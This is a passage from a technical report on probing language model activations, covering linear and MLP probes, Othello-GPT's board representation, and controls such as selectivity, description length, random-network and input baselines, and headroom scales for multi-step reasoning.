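It is less clear how general this is. One commenter on the post tested a different model on product reviews, using the Alice label and the review's sentiment as the two features. Linear probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. The commenter had low confidence in this early result. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a very small model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

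One reader's explanation is that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. In the four-point example, this would be like adding a third entry equal to 0.1 times x₁x₂. The four points then no longer lie in one plane, and a linear probe can separate the classes using the third entry alone. Noise in that entry makes small differences harder to read. Marks thought the probes were most likely adding up faint signals from many other features that correlate with the combination.

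A linear probe may be able to read the exclusive-or of two inputs that are each linearly readable. But its success is weak evidence that the model needed the combination, since linear probes can also read combinations that seem useless.

### Othello-GPT and its nonlinear code

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of a disc after 30 moves depends on which moves flipped it, and that depends on the board at each of those moves.

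In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, such as "E3, D3", with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained a second model on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model's predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time.

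They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the hidden state after the latest move. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
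| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| MLP | Random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| MLP | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

At layer 7, the MLP probe's error on the trained network was 1.7%, and its nonlinear gain was 20.5 percentage points. The random network's hidden states also carry information about the moves, so if the MLP probe could have worked out the flips from any record of the moves, it should have done well on that network too. It got 26.2% of squares wrong there, hardly better than the linear probe. This suggests that the trained model computes the flips itself, although it may also record the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

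The probe results don't show whether the model uses the board, so Li and colleagues changed the hidden states. They kept the MLP probe's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state h until the probe reported a board B′ in which one square had changed:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h),B')}{\partial h}.$$

Here p(h) is the probe's prediction, L is its loss against the desired board and α is the step size. They did this at the latest move in layer 4 and in every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on B′, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. The average fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on another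 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have taken the right moves for those boards from a remembered game.

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The interventions support the claim that the model represents and uses the board, but they are weaker evidence that the representation is nonlinear.

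### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) applied the relabelling described earlier to this network. When each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 98.7% for the best MLP probe using black and white labels.

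The two sets of labels are related by an exclusive-or. Write r = +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Write t = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour c, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = r\,t.$$

| Whose disc (r) | Player to move (t) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | White (−1) |
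| Yours (−1) | Black (+1) | White (−1) |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | Black (+1) |

These are the four points of the opponents example. If the model stores whose disc it is and whose turn it is in separate directions, a linear probe can read both but not the disc's colour. An MLP probe only has to multiply the two to get the colour.

This also explains why linear probes with black and white labels scored about 75% and not much lower. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and a probe can easily identify them because a square's emptiness depends only on whether it has been played. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time (53% plus half of the remaining 47%). Most of the published linear scores for black and white lie between 74% and 80%.

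Nanda and colleagues also changed the board with far simpler interventions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. They also removed discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

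Li and colleagues' interventions worked even though they labelled discs by colour. The player to move is fixed in any one position, so changing a disc from black to white also changes whether it is "mine" or "yours". The gradient method could therefore have moved the hidden state along the mine–yours direction, so its success doesn't show that the model stores colour.

Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which fits this account. One reason to encode the board this way is that whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so a model that stores ownership can apply the same rule on every turn.

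Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got almost the same scores, at most 75.8% for black and white, and 99.5% for mine and yours. They intervened on one layer at a time, which worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Intervening in the last two layers had no effect on the next move, even though the linear probe was most accurate there. This may have been because the model had already used the board to choose its move. In a one-layer model, the board was linearly readable, but changing it did not affect the moves as predicted.

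The model may rely less on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that the model often predicted the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first read the whole board. Changing the board after move 30 still changed its predictions, so the model probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, objected that trained probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and tested how well a linear map could align one model's hidden states with another's. The aligned states were very similar, which they take as stronger evidence that the models learn the board. But all the models received the same moves, so two models that stored only the moves might also align well. The method also cannot show whether the models represent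 discs by colour or by ownership.

### How much of the board the MLP probe recovered

A probe can score well without detecting flips, because flipped discs are a minority of the board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a summary of the game that recorded whether each square had been played on, by whom, and how long ago, but left out flips. The classifiers labelled 80% of squares correctly.

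Garg treats this score as a floor. The headroom is the distance from the floor to the highest possible score, which is 1.0 because the moves determine the board. On black and white labels, his MLP probe scored 0.89, recovering only 45% of the headroom. His linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model had computed any flips.

The 45% figure may reflect the probe's training data more than the model. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and he calls his scores lower bounds for that reason. Li and colleagues' error of 1.7% would correspond to about 91% of the headroom if Garg's floor also applied to their test games.

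With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe trained on the same small sample scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom. The model and the games were the same as with "black" and "white" labels, so the information was present in both cases. But with "black" and "white" labels, the MLP probe had to find both ownership and turn among 512 entries and learn to multiply them, and 4,700 positions were apparently too few to learn this.

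Garg's floor for the new labels is almost the same, at 0.81, so they are not much easier to predict from the moves. When he gave linear probes the hidden state as well as the summary, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for mine and yours but did not rise for black and white. With only the black and white labels, the linear probe results would have suggested that the model had computed no flips.

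### Checking the label before explaining the gain

When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the researcher may have chosen the wrong label. In Othello-GPT, the gain was large when probes were trained to predict whether a piece was black or white, because the model stores ownership (whether the piece belongs to the player about to move) instead of colour. Colour is recoverable from this model but not linearly readable, and that does not show that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

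Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. It's unclear whether to call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law. The label depends on which quantity the researcher decided to look for, and the network's computation is the same either way.

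A researcher who suspects that a second variable is mixed into the label can check by holding that variable fixed. In Othello, this means training one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both probes should succeed, because "black" always means "mine" in the first group and "yours" in the second. A single probe on all the positions fails because the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next.

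The same check applies to language. Suppose a linear probe can't tell whether Anna is lying in a dialogue between Anna and Ben. The model may represent whether the current speaker is lying, which answers the question about Anna only when combined with who is speaking. Separate probes for Anna's turns and Ben's turns would test this. If they succeed where the combined probe failed, relabelling may remove the need for an MLP probe. But each probe has less training data than the combined one, so its failure is weaker evidence. Trying many relabellings also requires a fresh test set, as a search over layers does.

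## Training an MLP probe and ruling out that it did the reasoning itself

If the linear probe still fails after relabelling and the earlier checks, the next step is to train an MLP probe on the same hidden states. It will often score higher, but the score is hard to interpret because a probe flexible enough to read a nonlinear code is usually flexible enough to do a step of the reasoning itself.

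*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The experiment took the hidden state of a subject from one sentence and that of a verb from another, and trained probes to predict whether the two words agree in number. Each probe received 60 scores, 30 from linear probes applied to each word. On Pythia-410m, a small language model, a linear probe on these scores reached an AUROC of 0.755, and a probe that could multiply two linear readings reached 0.955. Because the words came from different sentences, the model never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agree. The whole 20-point gain therefore came from the probe's own multiplication.

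### Raising the capacity in steps

It is useful to try intermediate probes between a linear probe and a large MLP, because the step at which the score rises is a clue to how the network encodes the target. Ivanova and colleagues argue that when the question is how a network represents something, the form of the probe is the hypothesis being tested. The table gives the probe sizes for hidden states with 4,096 entries and a target with 100 classes.

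| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.41 million |
| Quadratic, on the 64 directions with most variance | 0.21 million |
| Linear plus one product of two linear readings per class | 1.2 million |
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 4.3 million |
| Two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 5.3 million |

A full quadratic probe on all 4,096 entries would need about 840 million parameters, so the table has two reduced versions. If the score jumps at the quadratic step, the target probably depends on a product of two quantities, as in the exclusive-or, and the researcher can look for those two quantities and perhaps relabel. A code like the parity of digits on a circle would produce a jump at the first hidden layer. If only the second hidden layer helps, the researcher should suspect that the probe is doing the reasoning itself, because it can now do one step in each layer.

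The comparison is fair only if every probe gets the same hidden states, the same training questions and the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and weight decay. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained two probes to read parts of speech from GPT-2, an MLP that received a learned mixture of all twelve layers and a logistic regression that received only the last layer. The MLP was right 94.0% of the time and the logistic regression 89.6%, but some of this difference may come from the layers.

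The MLP probe's gain over the linear probe also needs an error bar. Both probes answer the same test questions, so the error should be calculated from the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose that out of 600 questions, the MLP probe alone is right on 60 and the linear probe alone on 30. The gain is 30/600, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. If many of the questions are about the same people, the true standard error is larger, and the researcher should estimate it by resampling people instead of questions.

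### Probe families that do not depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor propose choosing a probe family that stays the same under any change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two models can compute the same function but store their hidden states in different coordinates. If a probe family can read a property in one set of coordinates but not in the other, its result depends partly on which coordinates the model happens to use.

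At the last layer they can say exactly which changes those are. Let h and h′ be the final hidden states of two models with the same outputs, and let Λ and Λ′ be the matrices that turn the states into output scores. Then Λ′h′ = Λh for every input. If the columns of Λ′ are linearly independent, this equation can be solved for h′:

$$h' = Mh, \qquad M = (\Lambda'^{\top}\Lambda')^{-1}\Lambda'^{\top}\Lambda.$$

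M is invertible if Λ also has independent columns and the hidden states span the whole space. Output layers with a bias also allow a constant shift, so the general form is the affine map h′ = Mh + c.

Lee and Kondor then prove that very few families pass the test. If a finite-dimensional vector space of continuous functions is unchanged by every affine map and contains more than the zero function, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree one gives the linear probes and degree two the quadratic ones.

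A probe limited to a few products of entries does not pass. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and turns the single product h₁h₂ into (u² − v²)/2, which has two terms. Lee and Kondor tested this with 64 entries. When they changed the coordinates, a probe limited to its original 50 products went from fitting the target to an R² of −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average. They could rewrite a full quadratic probe for the new coordinates with no loss. Probes that multiply a few linear readings, such as the third one in the table above, also pass if they keep their lower-degree terms, because a linear reading stays linear after an affine change.

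The theorem does not rule out MLP probes of a fixed width, because the sum of two such probes generally needs twice the width. These probes also pass the test, since the first layer applies W₁h + b₁, and W₁ and b₁ can absorb any affine change of h. Training does depend on the coordinates, because weight decay penalises large weights, and stretching one direction of the hidden state changes which weights have to be large. Whitening, which rescales the states to have equal variance in every direction, removes this dependence but amplifies noise in directions where the states hardly vary.

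The argument is also limited because the symmetry is exact only at the last layer. Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers, where researchers usually look for intermediate results, may follow different rules. Their principle is a good reason to include a quadratic probe among the steps and to avoid probes tied to individual entries, but it is not a reason to stop at polynomials.

### Planting a signal that the probe should find

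An MLP probe's failure is evidence that a signal is absent only if the probe would have detected the signal had it been present. Researchers can test this with a positive control, by planting a nonlinear signal in the data and checking whether the probe detects it.

Lee and Kondor did this with artificial hidden states. They hid two random signs, each +1 or −1, in vectors of 64 entries and used probes to predict whether the signs were equal. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.501 and the quadratic probe's was 1.000. They also placed points around a circle with alternating labels, like the odd and even digits in the earlier example. With 2N points, polynomial probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance, while those of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate, for every N from two to eight.

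A stricter test plants the signal in the real hidden states. Choose two random directions u and v, draw two random signs a and b for each question, and replace h with

$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,(a\,u + b\,v).$$

The label to predict is the product ab. The strength s should be low enough that linear probes read a and b only about as well as they read the real ingredients, such as the person and the relation. The researcher then trains every probe in the table on as many questions as the real task has. The linear probe should be right half the time, and higher accuracy suggests a leak. If the MLP probe is also right only half the time, its failure on the real target is almost no evidence about the model.

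Failures of this kind are common when the hidden state is large and the questions are few. In the agreement experiment, the information in the 60 scores came from the hidden states, so the raw hidden states contained at least as much information. Yet a probe that multiplied raw hidden states scored at least 20 points lower than the one that multiplied two readings of the 60 scores. On Pythia-410m, a full quadratic probe on the 60 scores reached 0.872, compared with 0.955 for the single product, although the quadratic probe can represent that product. It scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so it had overfitted.

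### How a probe can learn the composition as a lookup table

Multi-step targets have a pitfall of their own. Suppose the hidden state at the end of the Shakira question holds the person and the requested relation in separate linear directions and holds nothing else. The model has not yet worked out either Colombia or Bogotá. Let e · h equal 1 when the question is about Shakira and r · h equal 1 when it asks for the capital of the country of birth, and let both be 0 otherwise. The hidden unit

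$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e\cdot h + r\cdot h - 1)$$

is then 1 for that one combination of person and relation, and 0 for all others. Connecting it to the label "Bogotá" stores one fact.

With 200 people and five questions about each person's country (its capital, currency, continent and so on), there are 1,000 combinations. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units has enough for one per combination. Picking one of 100 answers takes 6.6 bits, so the whole table takes about 6,600 bits, which is tiny for a probe with 4.3 million parameters. A trained probe will probably find a more compact solution, but this construction shows that the probe has enough capacity to memorize the table.

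A linear probe can memorise some tables too. If every question asks for the same thing, the answer depends only on the person, and the probe can store each person's answer in its 0.41 million parameters. It can also handle the example above, because a capital is never the answer to a question about currency. The probe gives "Bogotá" one point if the person is Colombian and another if the question asks for a capital, so the right answer scores 2 and every other answer scores at most 1.

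The linear probe fails when different relations share the same answers. Suppose each question asks for the capital of either the country where someone was born or the country where they live. Maria was born in Colombia and lives in Peru, and Luis was born in Peru and lives in Colombia. The birth and residence answers are Bogotá and Lima for Maria, and Lima and Bogotá for Luis, which is the exclusive-or again. Adding a contribution from the person to one from the relation can't get all four answers right, but an MLP probe can memorise them. The results then look the same as if the model had computed the answers and stored them nonlinearly.

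### Which splits block the lookup

A lookup table only works on test questions whose entries the probe saw in training, so how much it helps depends on how the questions are split between training and test.

| What the test set holds out | Lookup it blocks | Lookup that still works |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of the same questions | None | Person and relation to answer |
| New combinations of a known person and a known relation | Person and relation directly to answer | Person to country, then country and relation to answer |
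| New people | Anything that starts from the person | Country and relation to answer |
| New people from new countries | Anything that starts from the person or the country | None, though similar countries may help |

A random split over questions is usually of the first or second kind. Even holding out combinations can let the probe do both hops itself. If the training set contains "capital, Shakira, Bogotá", the probe can learn to group Shakira with the other people whose capital is Bogotá, learn the group's currency from questions about those people, and then correctly answer a new question about Shakira's currency. When the target is the intermediate result, holding out combinations gives no protection, because Shakira's country is the same in every question about her.

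Holding out people is much better for the intermediate result, because the probe can't have memorized the answer for people outside its training data and can at most infer it from their names. The split is weaker for the final answer. If the state encodes Colombia linearly, the probe can learn from other Colombians to map Colombia to Bogotá, so its success on new people shows only that the model computed the first hop.

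Holding out countries closes that gap, but not when the probe predicts capitals. A classifier cannot choose a label that never appears in its training data, and if no training question is about Colombia, none has the answer Bogotá. Garg and Shani (2026) had to drop 53 of 295 test captions for this reason in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The probe therefore has to predict something that several countries share, such as the continent.

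No train/test split can rule out that the probe has learned a rule itself, such as the addition in (3 + 4) × 2. For arithmetic and games, researchers must rely on the controls below, most of which detect memorisation better than they detect a learned rule.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built a part-of-speech control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn the task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, two probes with almost the same accuracy on real part-of-speech tagging had very different accuracy on the control task.

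| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The wide MLP probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random control task, so its small advantage could easily come from memorisation. On a second task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the MLP probe gained 3.3 points over the simpler probe. But it scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

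Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the MLP probe far more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets also helped, but only at some settings. Dropout and early stopping did not reliably help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time.

In the two-hop example, a control task would assign each person a random country and keep it for every question about that person. This works only if the same people appear in training and test. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can't beat chance on the control task for words it did not see in training, so if the training and test sets contain different people, every probe scores at chance on the control. That split already prevents the memorisation that the control task measures, so selectivity adds no information.

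Li, Cotterell and Sachan object that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. They gave every word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had, and compared the trained GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were random. The MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and the logistic regression's from 48.8% to 35.8%. If only the probe's capacity mattered, the scores on the two networks should have been similar. A control score therefore also reflects how easily the probe can tell words apart in a given hidden state.

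This objection is strong against comparisons of selectivity across layers or models. Hewitt and Liang found ELMo's second layer more selective than its first, and they suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first. The objection matters less when both probes read the same hidden states, as they must when measuring the nonlinear gain.

High selectivity shows that a probe is bad at memorising arbitrary labels. The bigger problem for multi-step tasks is that such a probe can still be good at combining two inputs. For example, a probe with two hidden units can compute an exclusive-or but memorise almost nothing. A better control keeps the same inputs and changes how they are combined. If the model has to add two numbers, the researcher can also train the probe to predict their difference. If the probe predicts the difference as well as the sum, it is probably computing both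 itself. The control isn't perfect, since exclusive-or experiments on Llama-2 suggest that models sometimes compute combinations they have no obvious use for.

### Description length

Selectivity compares accuracies, which don't show how much effort the probe needed to reach them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures accuracy and effort together. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can recover every label. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs to send them. But Bob doesn't have her probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

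The online code does this without ever sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. Alice sends a first block of labels with no compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way until she has sent all n labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total length in bits is

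$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where θᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Each term in the sum is the probe's total loss on a block that it has not yet seen.

In a small invented example with 1,600 questions and ten countries, an uncompressed label takes 3.32 bits. The same MLP probe learns two targets. Target A follows a simple pattern in the hidden states, while target B is a set of labels that the probe has to piece together from many cases.

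| Questions sent | Trained on | Loss per question, A | Bits, A | Loss per question, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 3.32 | 332 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 3.3 | 330 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 1.2 | 240 | 3.0 | 600 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.7 | 280 | 2.0 | 800 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Total | | | 1,452 | | 2,462 |

The probe does equally well on both targets on the last block, so final loss alone would not distinguish them. The code for B is 70% longer because the probe needed far more examples to reach that performance. Sending all the labels uncompressed would take 5,315 bits.

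Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, this time measuring description length. On ELMo's word embeddings, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. One layer up, accuracy was 91.9% on the random tags and 97.5% on the real ones, with codes of 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe settings on the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

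They also used a second code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training with this code removes units that add more bits than they save. For ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. Training kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length can also help determine how much capacity a probe should have. The method is classically used to choose between classes of model, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) explains that the class with the shorter code is preferred. If an MLP probe scores three points higher than a linear one but has a longer code, its extra flexibility added more to the code length than it saved.

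A short code is evidence that the probe isn't a lookup table, which takes many examples to fill, but not that the model did the reasoning. When the two ingredients are easy to read from the model's activations, an MLP probe can learn to combine them from a few hundred examples, and its code will be short too.

### Randomly initialised networks

Another control is to train the probe on a network with random weights, as in the Othello-GPT experiments. Any information the probe decodes from that network comes from the input and the probe's own computation.

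Probe accuracy depends heavily on how much of the network is randomised. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's weights, their MLP probe's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. When Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The models and probes differ, but most of the contrast probably comes from the embeddings, since a word's usual part of speech is a good guess at its actual one. Keeping the trained embeddings is the right design for multi-step questions. Without them, a probe may do badly simply because it can't identify the people and relations, and it would then score higher on the trained network for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

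A small loss of accuracy can hide a real difference in how easily a probe reads the information. In Voita and Titov's experiment, encoding the real part-of-speech tags took 192 kilobits with the trained layers and 294 with the random ones, so the trained layers made the part of speech much easier to read.

Even a large advantage over the random network, such as the one for Othello-GPT, doesn't rule out that the probe did the last reasoning step. A trained model may represent the person and the relation in clean, separate directions, while random layers scramble the input. An MLP probe can combine the clean representations far more easily, so it could do better on the trained model even if that model never combined them itself.

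### Input baselines

For an input baseline, the researcher trains the same kinds of probe on a direct description of the input, such as the words of the prompt, instead of the network's activations, and compares the scores.

Garg and Shani used this method to test whether CLIP's text encoder keeps track of spatial relations. They took captions of up to five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", and changed one relation, for example from "on" to "beneath". They trained probes on the original captions to classify the relation as one of 16, then tested them on the edited captions. The score is the share of edited captions where the probe identifies the new relation, minus chance. As an input baseline, they gave the same probes a bag of words, which is the count of each word, without word order.

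| Input to the probe | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | +0.045 | +0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | +0.107 | +0.165 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | +0.057 | +0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | +0.066 | +0.086 |
| Bag of words | +0.359 | +0.218 |

The hidden states come from the last token of the caption, which CLIP uses as its summary. At layer 2 the nonlinear gain is 17 percentage points, but this is not good evidence for a nonlinear code of spatial relations, because the same MLP probe scores +0.218 on the bag of words (last row). With 242 test captions, each of these scores has a standard error of about three points, so there is no detectable difference between them.

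The scores match, but the gains do not. On the bag of words, the linear probe reaches +0.359 and the MLP probe scores lower. The fair baseline is therefore the best score any probe gets from the input, and every layer of CLIP falls well short of it. If the baseline had used only the MLP probe, layer 2 would have looked as good as the input.

Garg and Shani conclude that the relation is mostly lost from the summary token, not hidden there in nonlinear form. Which token the probe reads matters more than the type of probe. A linear probe on the tokens of the relation word itself scored +0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. Their case against a nonlinear code at the last layer is reasonable but not conclusive, because the MLP probe had only 1,196 training captions, and some of those were used to decide when to stop training. Planting a known signal and checking whether the probe finds it would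 show whether that was enough data.

The best way to deal with an input baseline is to design the task so that the baseline can't beat chance. Garg and Shani did this by swapping subject and object, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". Both captions contain the same words, so a bag-of-words baseline can't do better than 50%. A probe on CLIP's last layer told original from swapped captions with 57.4% accuracy. Even that may overstate how much CLIP encodes about which object is where, because the original order is usually more plausible. In a multi-step task, "the mother of Anna's father" and "the father of Anna's mother" would make a similar pair.

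A bag-of-words baseline is too weak for a nonlinear probe on a multi-step task. A stronger baseline gives the MLP probe the separate pieces of information needed to work out the answer, encoded as cleanly as possible. The input could have one entry per person and one per relation, or it could be the outputs of linear probes that read the people and relations from the hidden state. If the MLP probe predicts the answer as well from this input as from the full hidden state, the hidden state adds nothing beyond those pieces of information.

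### Floors and headroom

The baselines above give a score to beat, and the task itself sets a highest possible score. Garg, who applied this idea to Othello-GPT, turns the two into a general scale. The floor is the best prediction from a restricted set of inputs that the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best prediction from everything the model received. A probe's score then becomes

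$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The models receive each study's result and its sampling variance, a measure of how noisy that study is. The task has two steps because the models have to infer how much the true effect varies between studies before they can weight the studies correctly. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor uses the sampling variances alone.

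On data in which sampling noise dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this drop doesn't show that the representation became worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%. The new data contained less information about the variation between studies, and the models kept about the same share of it as before.

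Headroom can disappear because the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or because the input contains little information about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. The second effect was by far the larger in Garg's experiment. Both can happen as a reasoning task gets longer.

Conditional probing, which measures only what the hidden state adds to the baseline, does not correct for a change in headroom. With linear probes, it gave a gain of 0.58 on the original data and 0.31 on the new data. But the available headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain was 95% of what was possible above the floor in both cases.

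The floor for a published result can be high. One group trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained a classifier on short sequences of characters and words from the same conversations and got 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores don't show whether the model represents the user.

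Testing on a different kind of data can lower the floor, which is the accuracy achievable from wording alone. For statements of the form "X is larger than Y", that floor was at least 0.97. When Garg trained on these number comparisons and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, it fell to 0.49, while the published truth probes still scored 0.97. A higher score on the original statements would have been much weaker evidence that the probes use more than the wording.

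The scale depends on the choice of restricted inputs, which is awkward in multi-step tasks. If the restricted inputs are the 3, the 4 and the 2 in (3 + 4) × 2, they determine the answer. The floor then equals the ceiling, so the probe's score is uninformative. Garg avoided this in Othello by leaving the flips out of his summary of the game.

A more general solution is to limit the floor's computation instead of its information. The researcher trains an MLP probe on the clean ingredients, with the same architecture and number of training questions as the probe on the hidden states, and uses its score as the floor. This measures how much of the reasoning a probe of that size can learn to do by itself. If the probe scores 70% from the ingredients and 90% from the hidden states, and the ceiling is 100%, the hidden states close two-thirds of the gap between floor and ceiling, which is evidence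 that the model did some of the reasoning. If the probe also scores 90% from the ingredients, the nonlinear gain is not evidence of this. Longer chains are usually harder for a small probe to learn, so the floor should fall as hops are added, and success on four hops is more informative than success on two.

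## What MLP probes have found on multi-step tasks

An experiment on language models playing simple games is the closest match to the failure this report starts from. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes to predict a hidden fact about the opponent. The probes did well when the fact took one inference to work out and badly when it took two or three. The accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers fell in the same way, and Sobotka et al. take this as evidence that the models themselves fail at the combined inference.

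### Guessing the opponent's type

In each round, the model and its opponent choose A or B at the same time. The opponent is one of two types and never changes its strategy. The prompt describes both types, lists the moves so far and asks for the model's next move. The probe predicts the opponent's type from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and guessing would be right half the time. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

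There are three versions of the task:

- **One hop.** The prompt gives each type's probability of playing A, for example 0.28 and 0.63. The model has to estimate how often the opponent plays A and pick the closer type. After five A's in eight rounds, that is the second type.
- **Two hops.** Each round is red or blue, and each type has a different probability of playing A for each colour. The model has to estimate two frequencies and match the pair to a type.
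- **Three hops.** The prompt gives a payoff table for each type and no probabilities. The model has to work out how each type would play, estimate how often the opponent plays A and match the two.

The extra step in the three-hop version is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The example prompt describes zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Against the first type, the model earns 3.7 points for A if the opponent also plays A and 9.1 if the opponent plays B. For B it earns 8.5 and 4.2. At equilibrium, the opponent plays A with a probability y that makes the model's two actions equally good:

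$$3.7y + 9.1(1-y) = 8.5y + 4.2(1-y), \qquad y \approx 0.51.$$

The same calculation gives 0.70 for the second type, so a model that has seen six A's in eight rounds should guess that type.

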